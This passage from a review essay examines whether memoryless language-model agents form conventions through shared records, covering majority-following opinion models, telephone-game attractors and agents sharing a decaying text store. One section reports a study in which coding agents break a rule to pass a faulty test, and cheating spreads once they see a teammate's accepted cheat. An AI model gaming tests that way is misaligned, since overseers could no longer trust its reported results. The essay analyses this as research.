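
With 25 possible messages, pairs with notebooks succeeded 86.7% of the time, against 74.7% for pairs that saw only the last 20 rounds. With just eight messages for the eight objects, both designs averaged 54.2%, because an early clash between two objects was hard to repair. Private notes could also do harm. Senders with notebooks sometimes gave an established message a new meaning, which undid what the receiver had learned. When the private memory was a list of slots, it filled up with outdated and conflicting entries.

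When the code was large, seeing more history did not make up for the lack of notes. With 64 possible messages, pairs without notes succeeded 52% of the time whether they saw the last 20 rounds or the last 40. Pairs with notebooks reached 94% with only ten rounds of history. These figures come from single runs, so they are only suggestive.

Talebirad and colleagues call the agents without notes stateless, but the program still gives each one a private memory of the last 20 rounds. The two agents' memories are identical, though, because the same pair plays every round and both see the same messages, targets and results. A pair without notes is therefore close to two memoryless agents reading one common log. The success of these pairs suggests that such a log can support a code between two partners with fixed roles. It doesn't show that a log could do the same for a population, where agents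 meet different partners and their histories diverge.

The public table is the closest thing in these experiments to a designed shared record. Pairs that had it succeeded 72.0% of the time in the first 50 rounds, compared with 40.0% for pairs without notes or a table. Talebirad and colleagues leave it out of their later comparisons because agents can read the code from the table without forming a convention internally. For memoryless agents, though, a code that exists only in a shared record is the case that matters. But these agents also had their own histories, and the program controlled what went into the table, so the experiment can't show what effect the table would have had by itself.

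### The condition nobody ran

These experiments measure how private memory shapes agreement, but none of them replaces a population's private histories with a shared record. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert deliberately left out a memory length of zero, except in a check for bias, where 2,000 prompts without history produced a nearly even spread over the ten letters. Two such agents would match about one time in ten, however long they played, because they would have neither a memory nor a record to learn from.

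It is harder to predict what they would do with a record. The fit with fictitious play suggests that agents mainly follow the letter others have used most often. If so, a public list of choices could supply the information they need. But Llama 3.1 also relied on knowing which choice was its own. After a mismatch between Q and M, an agent that had played Q chose M 95% of the time, while one that had played M chose it again 0.5% of the time. A memoryless agent that reads "one agent played Q, the other played M" can't tell which choice was its own, so it can't use that to decide what to play next.

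Private histories also differ from agent to agent, which could explain how neighbouring clusters kept different letters. Agents that all read the same record would lose that source of variety, so they might agree sooner, but they might also amplify the model's tendencies sooner. Flint and colleagues therefore treat agents that see the whole population's state as a different kind of system from their own.

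## Memoryless models that see only the current state

In *Language Understanding as a Constraint on Consensus Size in LLM Societies*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) replaced private histories with a shared list of current choices. *Science Advances* published a revised version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, in 2026.

### Fifty agents and two letters

Half the agents start with one opinion and half with the other. At each step, the program picks an agent at random and calls the model with a fresh prompt. The prompt lists other agents as the agent's friends, with random strings such as "X7v" for names, and gives the opinion each one supports. It then asks which opinion the agent wants to support. It doesn't include the agent's own current opinion, offer a reward, ask the agents to agree or mention earlier rounds. The program replaces the agent's old opinion with the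 model's answer and picks another agent.

The two opinions are the letters "k" and "z". The program swaps the letters with probability one half before each update to cancel the models' mild bias toward one of them. One agent might read that 30 friends support "k" and 19 support "z", and the next might read almost the same list with the letters reversed.

This didn't work for "yes" and "no" because shuffling treats the two opinions equally but can't make an agent follow the group when its preference for a word outweighs the group's influence. Suppose an agent answers "yes" 99% of the time when everyone else supports "yes", and 60% of the time when everyone else supports "no". It then joins a unanimous group 99% of the time under one naming and 40% under the other, or about 70% on average.

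The shuffling ensures that these groups pass the test of arbitrariness. Because it keeps changing the word for each opinion, the groups can't settle on a word, only on an opinion that everyone supports. On a real feed, words keep their meanings, and a model's preference for one of them has its full effect.

De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024. With 50 agents and about ten updates per agent, groups running Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs. Groups running Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did, and their majorities stayed below 75%. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to go against small majorities.

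In the successful groups, agents agreed without remembering anything or knowing their own last choice. Llama 3.1 agents in the naming game with private memory relied heavily on knowing which choice had been theirs, but at least some models don't need to know this when they can see a complete list of current choices.

### The majority force

For nearly every model, one formula described how agents responded to the list:

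P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the number of agents supporting the first opinion minus the number supporting the other, divided by the group size. An even split gives m = 0, a 60–40 split gives 0.2, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. P(m) is the probability that the next agent picks the first opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β is the majority force. At β = 0 agents choose at random, and at very high values they always join the majority.

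In a group split 60–40, the majority's lead m is 0.2. If every agent chooses again after reading the same list, the expected new lead is tanh(βm). With β = 2 it is tanh(0.4), or 0.38, a split of about 69–31. Two more rounds raise it to 0.64 and then 0.86. With β = 0.8 the expected lead falls to 0.16, then 0.13 and 0.10. In the experiment agents update one at a time, so the lead changes in smaller steps but in the same direction.

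Near an even split, each extra percentage point of support for an opinion raises an agent's chance of picking it by β percentage points, so β = 1 matches proportional copying. As in the urn models, a large group can leave an even split only if its agents respond more steeply than that, with β above 1. Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, in which atoms line up with one another only under the same condition.

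The majority force varied with the model and, for some, with the wording of the prompt. Across the ten models, it correlated at 0.75 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding. Changing the randomness of the model's output made little difference. But the formula didn't fit Llama 3 70B's response to two of five differently worded prompts, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet's response to one of them. So β describes a model with a particular prompt, and it could change if a platform presented its posts differently.

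### Why unanimity takes a stronger force

A group with β = 2 doesn't quite reach full agreement, because even an agent that reads a unanimous list picks the other opinion with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or 1.8% at β = 2. The majority's lead stops growing at about 0.96, when 98% of agents support the same opinion.

In a group of 50, this produces about one dissenter at a time, so the group often becomes unanimous by chance. In a group of 1,000 it produces about 20, and all of them would have to fall into line at once. The expected number of dissenters in a group of N agents is roughly N × e^(−2β). It drops below one when:

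β > ½ log N

The logarithm is natural, so the threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the threshold differently, by asking when the group's random fluctuations are large enough to carry it from its usual majority to unanimity. Below the threshold, the time a group needs to become unanimous grows exponentially with its size.

For conventions, the lower threshold of β = 1 matters more. Nearly everyone would call a greeting used by 98% of a community one of its customs. A group with a majority force between the two thresholds can keep such a custom without ever being unanimous.

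### How large can an agreeing group be?

The majority force was weaker in larger groups, so De Marzo and colleagues looked for the group size beyond which a model's agents can no longer agree. The first version of their paper defined this critical size as the one at which β falls to 1. The revised version uses the size at which β falls to ½ log N, a stricter condition for all but the smallest groups.

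Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurements in July 2026 with the original prompt and six models, some of them much newer. Itkin showed the models lists of different lengths, fitted β at each length and used the fitted responses to simulate groups, taking β = 1 as the limit. The table combines these results with the sizes from the published version of the original study, as reported in ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*.

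| Model | First version (β = 1) | Published version (β = ½ log N) | Itkin (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 50 | about 30 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | not tested | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | not given | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | above 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-chat, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | not tested | no limit |

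The two figures for Llama 3 70B are compatible. If its majority force falls from about 1.7 at 30 agents to 1 at 50, both definitions give the reported result. The two figures for GPT-4o are harder to compare because they measure different things.

Itkin's figure for Llama is about 32 times the original one. Both use β = 1, so a difference in definition can't explain the gap. Itkin tested Llama 3.3 rather than Llama 3 and warns that the method overestimates β in small groups. Itkin therefore doesn't claim to match the original sizes, and relies only on the distinction between models whose majority force keeps falling and those whose force doesn't.

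Whether there is "no limit" on the size of a group that can reach consensus depends on how consensus is defined. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority almost perfectly at every length, so their groups should become unanimous at any size tested. DeepSeek's majority force stayed at about 1.9. According to the formula, about 97% of its agents would support the same opinion however large the group was, but unanimity would become rare beyond about 45 agents.

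### Reading the list or using it

Itkin argues that the size limit comes from perception. A 60–40 split has the same proportions in a list of ten as in a list of 1,000, so an agent that judged proportions accurately would respond equally strongly to both. In Itkin's tests, agents always followed a 75–25 majority, whatever the list's length, but their response to smaller majorities weakened as the list grew. When Itkin added a sentence stating how many agents supported each opinion, GPT-4o's majority force stopped falling and its size limit disappeared. The same sentence made no difference to DeepSeek, which already had no limit.

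De Marzo and colleagues had already tested whether poor counting could explain their results. They gave the ten models sequences of the letters "k" and "z" and asked which was more frequent. When the proportions varied widely, every model was right at least 94% of the time. When each letter made up between 40% and 60% of the sequence, accuracy ranged from 71.5% to 95%. On these harder sequences, when they were 501 letters long, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, GPT-4o 76% and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo agents couldn't follow the majority even in groups of 20, while GPT-4 Turbo agents could agree in groups of about 1,000.

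These scores count against the idea that the weaker models couldn't read the list, although a row of letters is easier to read than a list of names and opinions. In one control, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and its accuracy didn't decline as the list grew. Itkin takes this as evidence that the added sentence didn't work merely by lengthening the prompt. It also suggests that GPT-4o could find the majority in a long list when asked to, but didn't always do so when asked which opinion it wanted to support.

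On that reading, the added sentence worked by making the majority prominent. Itkin didn't test another sentence of similar length and prominence, so the experiment can't rule this out. Either way, how a platform presents its record can determine whether its agents form a convention. A visible count of likes or uses might be enough to produce one among agents that don't respond to the same information spread over hundreds of posts.

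If agents always follow a 75–25 majority, as Itkin's result suggests, a group that reaches one will become unanimous at any size tested, even if its β near an even split is below 1. The critical size would then limit a group's ability to start a convention from an even split, but not its ability to keep an existing one. The formula can't reproduce agents always following a 75–25 majority, since at β = 1 it predicts that only 73% would.

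### When the options have meanings

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, extended the experiment to opinions that models do care about in the sense that they favour one over the other. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions about subjects such as social justice and the environment. The agents again had no memory and saw a list of everyone else's opinions. To describe their choices, the researchers added a bias term, h, to the formula:

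P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

A positive h favours the first opinion. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, for example, an agent that reads an evenly split list picks the first opinion 60% of the time. A large group that starts evenly split will therefore end up with about 99% supporting the first opinion. But if the first opinion's share starts below about 40%, the group will end up with about 96% supporting the second. Both outcomes remain possible at β = 2 until h reaches about 0.27, when an agent that reads an evenly split list would pick the first opinion 74% of the time.

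Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B always ended up supporting "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 70% of agents started with "biological sex classification", some groups ended up supporting it and others switched to "gender self-identification". When 90% started with it, nearly all groups kept it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", by contrast, groups always ended up supporting renewable energy, whatever the starting split. More than 60% of the pairs tested with Gemma had two possible outcomes, according to the measured values of β and h.

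The researchers also added committed agents and later removed them. With the first pair, 35 committed agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after they left. With the energy pair, even 225 caused only a temporary change. Two groups of identical agents can therefore support opposite opinions because of what happened to them earlier. No agent remembers those events, but the list still reflects them, and each new agent that reads it helps to keep it that way.

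This is good evidence that a shared record can preserve a group's past, but weaker evidence of a new convention, because groups that started evenly split always reached the outcome the model favoured. The other outcome needed an uneven start or outside agents, so it wouldn't count as the alternative that Anagnou and Salge's definition requires for the first to be a norm.

De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that the original experiment had no stakes and no correct answer, and that goals or rewards would probably make coordination easier. The experiments don't test that prediction, but they show that agents will follow a majority without a reward for matching, which the naming games with private memory did not establish.

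### Rewriting one another's text

A list of opinions can only record who supports what, but jargon and shared stories depend on text that agents can change as they pass it on. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied such changes in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, using chains of 50 model calls. Each call contained only an instruction and the previous call's output, so the agents were memoryless and their only link was a single text that each one replaced.

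The chains started from 20 human-written scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. Depending on the task, the agent rephrased the text without changing its meaning, wrote something new inspired by it, or continued it. Perez and colleagues ran five chains for every combination of text, task and model, with six models from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families, for a total of 1,800.

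They measured four properties of each text. A classifier scored its toxicity from 0 to 1, and a word-based tool scored its positivity from −1 to 1. The Gunning fog index, which combines sentence length with the share of difficult words, estimated the years of schooling a reader would need. The fourth property was length in characters.

Researchers who study culture use the word "attractor" for a form that transmitted material tends to move towards from many starting points. To estimate its location, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

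final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process leads to the attractor's position, I/(1 − s). The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 600 characters and s is 0.4, the position is 1,000 characters and the strength is 0.6. A text of 2,000 characters would shrink to 1,400 after one chain, 1,160 after a second and 1,064 after a third.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and most texts quickly moved close to zero toxicity. Attraction was strongest when agents continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so a looser instruction gave the model's own tendencies more influence. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral.

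The result of one rewrite was often a poor guide to the result of a chain of rewrites. When agents took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but by the ninth step Llama's was much less toxic. Similarly, a memoryless agent's first reply to a feed may not show what the feed will look like after many agents have replied to one another.

Movement towards the same values from different starting points is the opposite of what the test of arbitrariness requires. It resembles what the theory of iterated learning predicts, which is that chains of learners return to their prior. Perez and colleagues don't want to assume that language models have priors as people do, so they treat an attractor only as the point where a repeated process settles. Under either interpretation, the result depends mainly on the model and the instruction, not on a chain's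 history.

The two Llama 3 models are a possible exception, because positivity gathered around two levels instead of one. If chains that started from the same text ended at different levels, chance early in each chain might have decided which level it reached. The fitted line can't show this because it allows positivity to settle at only one level.

The four measures also don't show whether a chain developed its own vocabulary or characters. Two chains could end with completely different stories that were equally long, positive and easy to read. Measured strength would be at its maximum if final texts varied widely but had no relation to their starting points. The experiment therefore shows that shared tendencies shape the tone of transmitted text, but leaves open whether a group could develop its own content. Agents in a chain also have no reason to match each other, and each sees only one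 text at a time, so no agent can see what most others do.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on agents' conduct instead of labels or text. Each agent worked on a programming problem in its own copy of the files, with up to 20 tool calls. It could see its own steps during that task, so it had private memory until the task ended. In most experiments it worked on only one problem and had no earlier work to remember.

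Agents in teams could also open a shared file containing the code their teammates submitted in the previous round, usually with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. Some could read a team chat. In the largest experiment, each agent saw only six neighbours' previous code.

Every problem had one faulty test, which an agent could pass only by breaking a rule in its instructions. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Vaid counted how many agents cheated to pass. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

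Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Comparing teams with lone agents would therefore have meant attributing an effect of the prompt to the group.

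The record itself had a large effect. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated when they saw none and 96% when they saw one. Seeing one also raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's went up from 17% to 58%. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

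Vaid then kept the cheat in the record and changed what the agents could read about it:

| Information added | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| The cheater's message recommending the cheat | 64% | 63% |
| An honest teammate's warning | 64% | 21% |
| Two warnings, with one cheater among six teammates | 76% | 2.5% |
| A line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |

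These comparisons come close to the test for a normative expectation, which holds others' behaviour fixed and varies their approval. The agents responded to both approval and disapproval, but the system's approval influenced them more than a teammate's objection. After a warning, 82% still cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if there was no label.

However, the warnings named the faulty test and repeated the rule, so they gave agents information as well as disapproval. Agents can likewise learn from an "accepted" label that a method works. Vaid notes that the record may spread cheating partly by supplying a working method, which would explain why many agents cheated even after seeing a rejected cheat. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions and rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

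Cheating also fails the test of arbitrariness, because it passed a check that honest work couldn't pass. Agents choosing between two greetings would have no such reason to prefer one. The spread of cheating still shows that a shared record can change agents' conduct.

The same behaviour could spread through a network without labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. But on Vaid's other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

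Two further experiments tested whether agents would keep cheating once the record that prompted it was gone. In both, an agent solved one problem while shown a record that either contained an accepted cheat or was empty. A second problem followed, always with an empty record. When it came in the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. The notes therefore passed on the tendency weakly, if at all. A custom among memoryless agents can last only if what they write down is enough to make the next reader continue it.

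## Stateless agents with a decaying text store

In Vaid's experiments, the notes one agent left for the next passed on little of the first agent's behavior. In a June 2026 study, Jones and Hauert let memoryless agents leave text for one another over 100 rounds, then looked for words and themes that outlasted any single piece of text.

Jones and Hauert made five runs with each of two mixes of language models. Each run had three agents and 100 cycles. Jones and Hauert call the agents stateless because they began every cycle with only a short prompt, the cycle number, and tools for using the shared text store and their inboxes.

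Entries turned to noise and disappeared after about 16 cycles, an age called the decay horizon. Text lasted longer only if agents wrote it out again, just as evaporating pheromone must be renewed to persist. Agents had to rewrite a story from the first cycle at least six times for it to reach the last cycle.

### One agent's turn

An agent typically begins by checking its ID and inbox, then looks for keys in the store. In the first cycle it finds nothing, and Jones and Hauert report that an agent with a plain prompt then concludes that it has nothing to do. Describing the agents as curious and creative did not change this, and the prompt also needed the instruction "Explore and play!"

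In later cycles the agent finds entries, some partly garbled. It infers from them what the group has been doing and takes continuing it as its own task. If the store holds half a story, the agent may summarise the story so far and add a scene.

Nobody assigns this work, so the store serves as both instructions and memory. Jones and Hauert compare it to a context window that the agents share and organise themselves. The agents keep returning to useful entries, condensing and rewriting them, which restarts their decay.

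The ID complicates the claim that these agents are memoryless. An agent that knows its ID could sign an entry and recognise the signature 10 cycles later, or leave instructions that only an agent with that ID should follow. It would then have something close to private memory inside the shared store. Giving agents a new random ID every cycle would prevent this.

### Habits of storage

Jones and Hauert compared the runs by how often agents listed the keys, how much stored text they let decay and how much they discarded. The runs fell roughly into three clusters, which they named Accumulators, Writers and Explorers. The names suggest groups that mainly built up old entries, produced new text or looked around. In the two Explorer runs, agents put much of their creativity into the names of keys instead of the text stored under them.

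Such differences are interesting only if they arise between groups with the same mix of models. If one mix always produced Explorers and the other never did, the difference in models would explain the strategy. If both kinds of group appeared within one mix, chance early in the run would be the more likely cause, because the agents started with the same prompt and an empty store. With only five runs per mix, a strategy that appears just twice is too little evidence to distinguish these explanations.

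Agents also began naming keys by cycle. Three agents that had never read the store might well do the same, because the cycle number is one of the few facts every agent receives. The number also shows how old an entry is and how soon it will disappear, which is useful whatever the others do. The practice still resembles a convention, since many naming schemes would work and sharing one helps agents find each other's entries.

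An experimenter could separate these explanations by leaving the cycle number out of the prompt, or by filling the first store with keys named differently, such as by colour. If later agents kept naming keys by colour, they would be following the record. If they went back to numbers, the habit would come mainly from the prompt and the models. The exact format would be better evidence than the number itself. If one group always wrote the number first and another group of the same models always wrote it last, each would have settled on a format that the prompt doesn't determine.

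### Words that outlast their entries

Jones and Hauert's vocabulary test identifies terms that agents kept using for longer than an entry could last in the store. A program searched the stored text for names, phrases and coinages. Names are capitalised words that are either missing from a dictionary or capitalised more often than not. Phrases are two or more consecutive capitalised words, sometimes joined by words such as "of". Coinages are words missing from the dictionary, many of them hyphenated.

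The program then kept only terms that were unique to one run and that agents used at least 10 times over 20 or more cycles, with no gap longer than 10 cycles. It also measured each term's coverage, the fraction of cycles within the term's span in which it appeared.

| Kind of term | Examples | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Aetheria, Lyra, Kael, Geometer | Often several uses per cycle; some lasted almost the whole run |
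| Phrases | Memory Palace, Void Garden, Pressure Valleys | Fewer uses than names, but long spans |
| Coinages | Ghost-Orchard, slime-trail, Aura-Polis | Usually gone within a few tens of cycles, with some exceptions |

The test catches some terms that have little to do with culture. "Unlike", "User" and "Current State" are among the most common unique terms in the ten runs. Two others, "semiprime" and "Harshad", are established terms for kinds of number, so the agents in that run had a lasting subject but hadn't invented a word for it. The program also couldn't recognise terms that agents in one run made up out of punctuation, and it didn't search the names of keys.

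Neither filter is convincing alone, but together they are much stronger, because a word that comes only from the models' weights is unlikely to be frequent in one run and absent from the others.

A rough calculation shows how strong they are. A term can pass the persistence filter by appearing in as few as three cycles, such as the 1st, 11th and 21st. Suppose agents wrote such a term without reading anything, with the same chance of about 3 in 100 in every cycle of every run. The chance that it would be missing from all 400 cycles of the other four runs with the same models is 0.97^400, or about 1 in 200,000. The chance is negligible for a name that agents used in nearly every cycle of one run.

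Something must therefore have carried information from cycle to cycle in those runs. The longest-lasting names survived several complete replacements of the store's contents, though no agent remembered them, and that is enough to pass the test of persistence. The group may not have invented the names, however, since the weights could have supplied a name once, which the group then kept.

### Where the names come from

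The names in Jones and Hauert's runs are common in fiction by language models. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in about half the stories and the name "Elara" in 13.1%. The most common name depended on the model: "Elias" for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "Mara" for GPT-5.4-Mini and "Elara" for OLMo.

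"Lyra" and "Kael" aren't among the common names in that study. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found "Kael" in stories by several of their 20 models, but not often. The evidence on "Lyra" is much weaker. In the Google developer forum post *Gemini cannot come up with unique name for characters*, a user who had generated over a hundred stories complained that "Elara" and "Lyra" turned up about 90% of the time.

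The filter for unique terms wouldn't reliably remove names like these, because a name the models introduce only occasionally can easily appear in just one of ten runs.

A model can also repeat an odd-looking word without any influence from a group. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned 20 of the most overused names, the models often settled on new favourites. Llama 3.3 70B used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times in about 200 independently generated stories. Someone who found "Zorvath" throughout a shared store might easily mistake it for a word the group had invented.

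A convention can still be arbitrary if it comes from a short list of options that everyone already favours, as long as different groups choose different ones. The players in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment also arrived with familiar names in mind. One of Jones and Hauert's groups wrote about Aetheria, another about a Ghost-Orchard and another about a Void Garden, so their words were at least partly arbitrary.

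The themes were much less varied. Gardens or orchards appear among the most common unique terms in four of the ten runs, under names such as "Ghost-Orchard", "Ghost-Garden" and "Garden Fragment". Museums, archives, monuments or memory palaces appear in five. The filter compares exact strings, so it counts "Ghost-Orchard" and "Ghost-Garden" as unrelated. A store full of decaying text gives agents an obvious reason to write about memory and ghosts, and groups that share a situation and the same models can reach the same theme separately. This fits what Perez and colleagues found in their telephone-game chains, where texts that started out different often became similar in general character.

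A stricter version of the vocabulary test would use the same models and prompt but empty the store and the inboxes before every turn. Three hundred such turns would produce as many texts as one run, none influenced by another. Jones and Hauert could then list the words and themes that the agents produce without a shared environment, including those that the prompt "Explore and play!" elicits but "Write a story" does not.

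### Recurrence in the text

Single words can't show whether a whole body of text is coherent, so Jones and Hauert used recurrence analysis, which looks for places where a sequence repeats something from earlier. Dale, Duran and Coco (2018), in *Dynamic Natural Language Processing with Recurrence Quantification Analysis*, explain the method for written texts. The words of the text run in order along both sides of a square grid, and a dot marks each cell where the row and column have the same word. If the text repeats a series of words in the same order, the dots form a diagonal line.

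The same works for passages. Suppose a text has eight passages about these subjects:

storm, feast, journey, riddle, storm, feast, journey, letter

Three subjects return, each four passages after its first appearance, so the dots make one diagonal line of length three. If the order of the last four passages is changed to feast, storm, letter, journey, the same three subjects return, but no two dots are next to each other on a diagonal because the text no longer repeats a sequence.

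Researchers summarise the pattern with two numbers. Determinism (DET) is the fraction of dots that lie on diagonal lines, which is 1 for the original order in the example and 0 for the altered one. Entropy (ENTR) measures how much the lengths of these lines vary. It is zero if all lines are equally long, as they might be in a text that repeats a single formula, and rises when short and long repetitions are mixed.

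For each run, Jones and Hauert joined all the text that agents had stored, in the order the agents wrote it. The combined texts were 75,000 to 149,000 words long, or 250 to 500 words per agent per cycle. They cut each text into chunks of 1,000 characters and used another model to turn every chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two chunks counted as a match if their numbers were close enough. They set the threshold so that one pair in ten matched in every text, so the results describe how the matches are arranged, not how many there are.

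They first compared the agents' texts with long books from among the most and least downloaded on Project Gutenberg, an online library. Both kinds of book fell in the same region of the graph, while the agents' texts had higher DET and ENTR. The agents repeated longer sequences of subjects than human authors did, and the sequences varied more in length.

A high DET does not indicate quality. Of the thousands of texts that Dale and colleagues analysed, the highest-scoring was *A Kindergarten Story*, a 1906 children's book that repeats itself from one section to the next. The comparison with human authors also doesn't show what interaction contributed, because the agents' texts differ from the books in two ways: language models wrote them, and several agents took turns. Jones and Hauert wanted to compare them with long texts by single models, but when asked for one, the same models either refused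 to continue after relatively few words or got stuck in loops.

### Past the decay horizon

The more relevant test is whether the text repeats sequences from more than 15 cycles earlier, since the original entries are nearly or completely gone by then. Each diagonal of the grid corresponds to one distance in time, so Jones and Hauert could calculate DET and ENTR separately for each distance. They then shuffled the chunks of each run 100 times and calculated the same figures for the shuffled texts. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses a similar baseline for words, shuffling them to change their order but not how often each one occurs.

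For each distance, Jones and Hauert measured how many standard deviations the real text was above the average of its shuffled versions. They summed these scores over all distances past the horizon, combining DET and ENTR so that only varied repetition would produce a high total. All ten runs had positive totals, ranging from 35.6 to 194.1. They conclude that the texts had a coherent structure that outlasted the store's contents.

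The texts certainly weren't in random order, but even a simple process can pass that test. Marwan (2010), in *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis*, warns that shuffling data points only destroys the correlations between them, and advises against using it to calculate confidence intervals. Marwan also gives an example of a process with a DET of 0.6 in which each value depends on the previous three plus noise. Such a process involves no plan or lasting memory, but it does have some order, which shuffling would remove.

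Agents with no store at all might also beat the shuffled baseline. If the prompt led every agent to begin its turn with a status report and then write a poem, the reports would resemble each other, and so would the poems. A typical turn fills two or three chunks, and a diagonal line needs only two, so lines would appear between the first cycle and the last even if no agent had read another's text. Shuffling would break these lines by separating the reports from the poems.

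Jones and Hauert may also have inflated the totals by using only diagonals with at least five lines. In a shuffled text of 750 chunks, a diagonal that compares passages 50 cycles apart would average about three lines and have five or more about a quarter of the time. Unless they applied the same minimum to the shuffled texts, the rule selects diagonals that happen to have many lines, and these tend to have high scores.

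A better baseline needs no new runs. The analysis could replace the earlier chunks in one run with chunks from another, and so compare one group's late passages with early passages by a different group of the same models. Routines that come from the prompt would produce lines in this comparison too. If late passages resembled their own group's early passages more than another group's, the difference would reflect the group's history.

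The vocabulary test is better evidence of persistence than the recurrence analysis, even though it looks at smaller units, because it compares groups with each other. The recurrence analysis compares each group only with a scrambled version of itself.

### Culture as reconstruction

Jones and Hauert describe their result as culture in the sense of the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber. They mean that the agents sustain a structure of meaning that outlasts the decay horizon. Sperber's account is an alternative to the meme, which Richard Dawkins introduced as a unit of culture that copies itself, much as a gene does.

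In *Cultural Attractors*, Sperber (2011) explains how *Little Red Riding Hood* has stayed recognisable through centuries of inaccurate retelling. People keep some parts of a story and rebuild others to suit themselves, so small changes ought to add up until the tale is lost. Sperber argues that the tale survives because the changes tend to go in the same directions. For example, someone who had only heard a version in which the wolf eats the child might well add a happy ending, which Sperber calls a cultural attractor.

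One item can also cause a similar one without being copied. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, mention contagious laughter. Hearing a laugh triggers another, but the second person already knew how to laugh. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), Sperber argues that even a causal chain of very similar items need not involve inheritance. Similarly, a language model that reads a fantasy story and introduces a character called Lyra may be responding to the genre rather than to an earlier use of the name.

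When stored text has decayed, an agent can't simply copy it and has to reconstruct what it used to say. Claidière and colleagues describe a student who corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake while taking notes. Language models can repair text in the same way, and should do so more reliably when the words are familiar. An agent that reads "L#ra" in a story about a distant kingdom has a good chance of restoring "Lyra", but "Gh#st-Or##ard" is harder to restore. This might be one reason names lasted longer than coinages in Jones and Hauert's runs, although characters' names also appear more often in a story than most other words. Planting a common name and a rare one in the same store would show whether the common one survives longer.

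Learning a single word can involve both copying and reconstruction. Claidière and colleagues point out that children can imitate the sound of "dog" but have to work out its meaning from what people say and do. Similarly, an agent could copy the spelling of "Ghost-Orchard" from the store, but each new reader has to reconstruct its meaning from whatever descriptions remain. The vocabulary test can track only the spelling, so it would count the term as persistent even if its meaning changed completely.

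The two views of culture differ partly in emphasis. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, describe one side as treating transmission mainly as preservation, which allows selection among variants, and the other as treating it as transformation. According to Scott-Phillips, both sides accept that people reconstruct what they learn but disagree about how much this matters for explaining culture.

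However, Sperber's account is awkward to apply to conventions. Attractors come from biases that members of a population share, and copies of a model share many biases. A group of agents could therefore have a stable culture in Sperber's sense because its members have the same prior.

Claidière and colleagues give a small model that makes this clear. Suppose English speakers use two pronunciations of "data", "dar-ta" and "day-ta". Each use of either leads to five more uses of the same one in the next period. Each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". If r is the number of uses of "dar-ta" for each use of "day-ta", then in the next period:

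r′ = (5r + 0.1) / (4r + 5)

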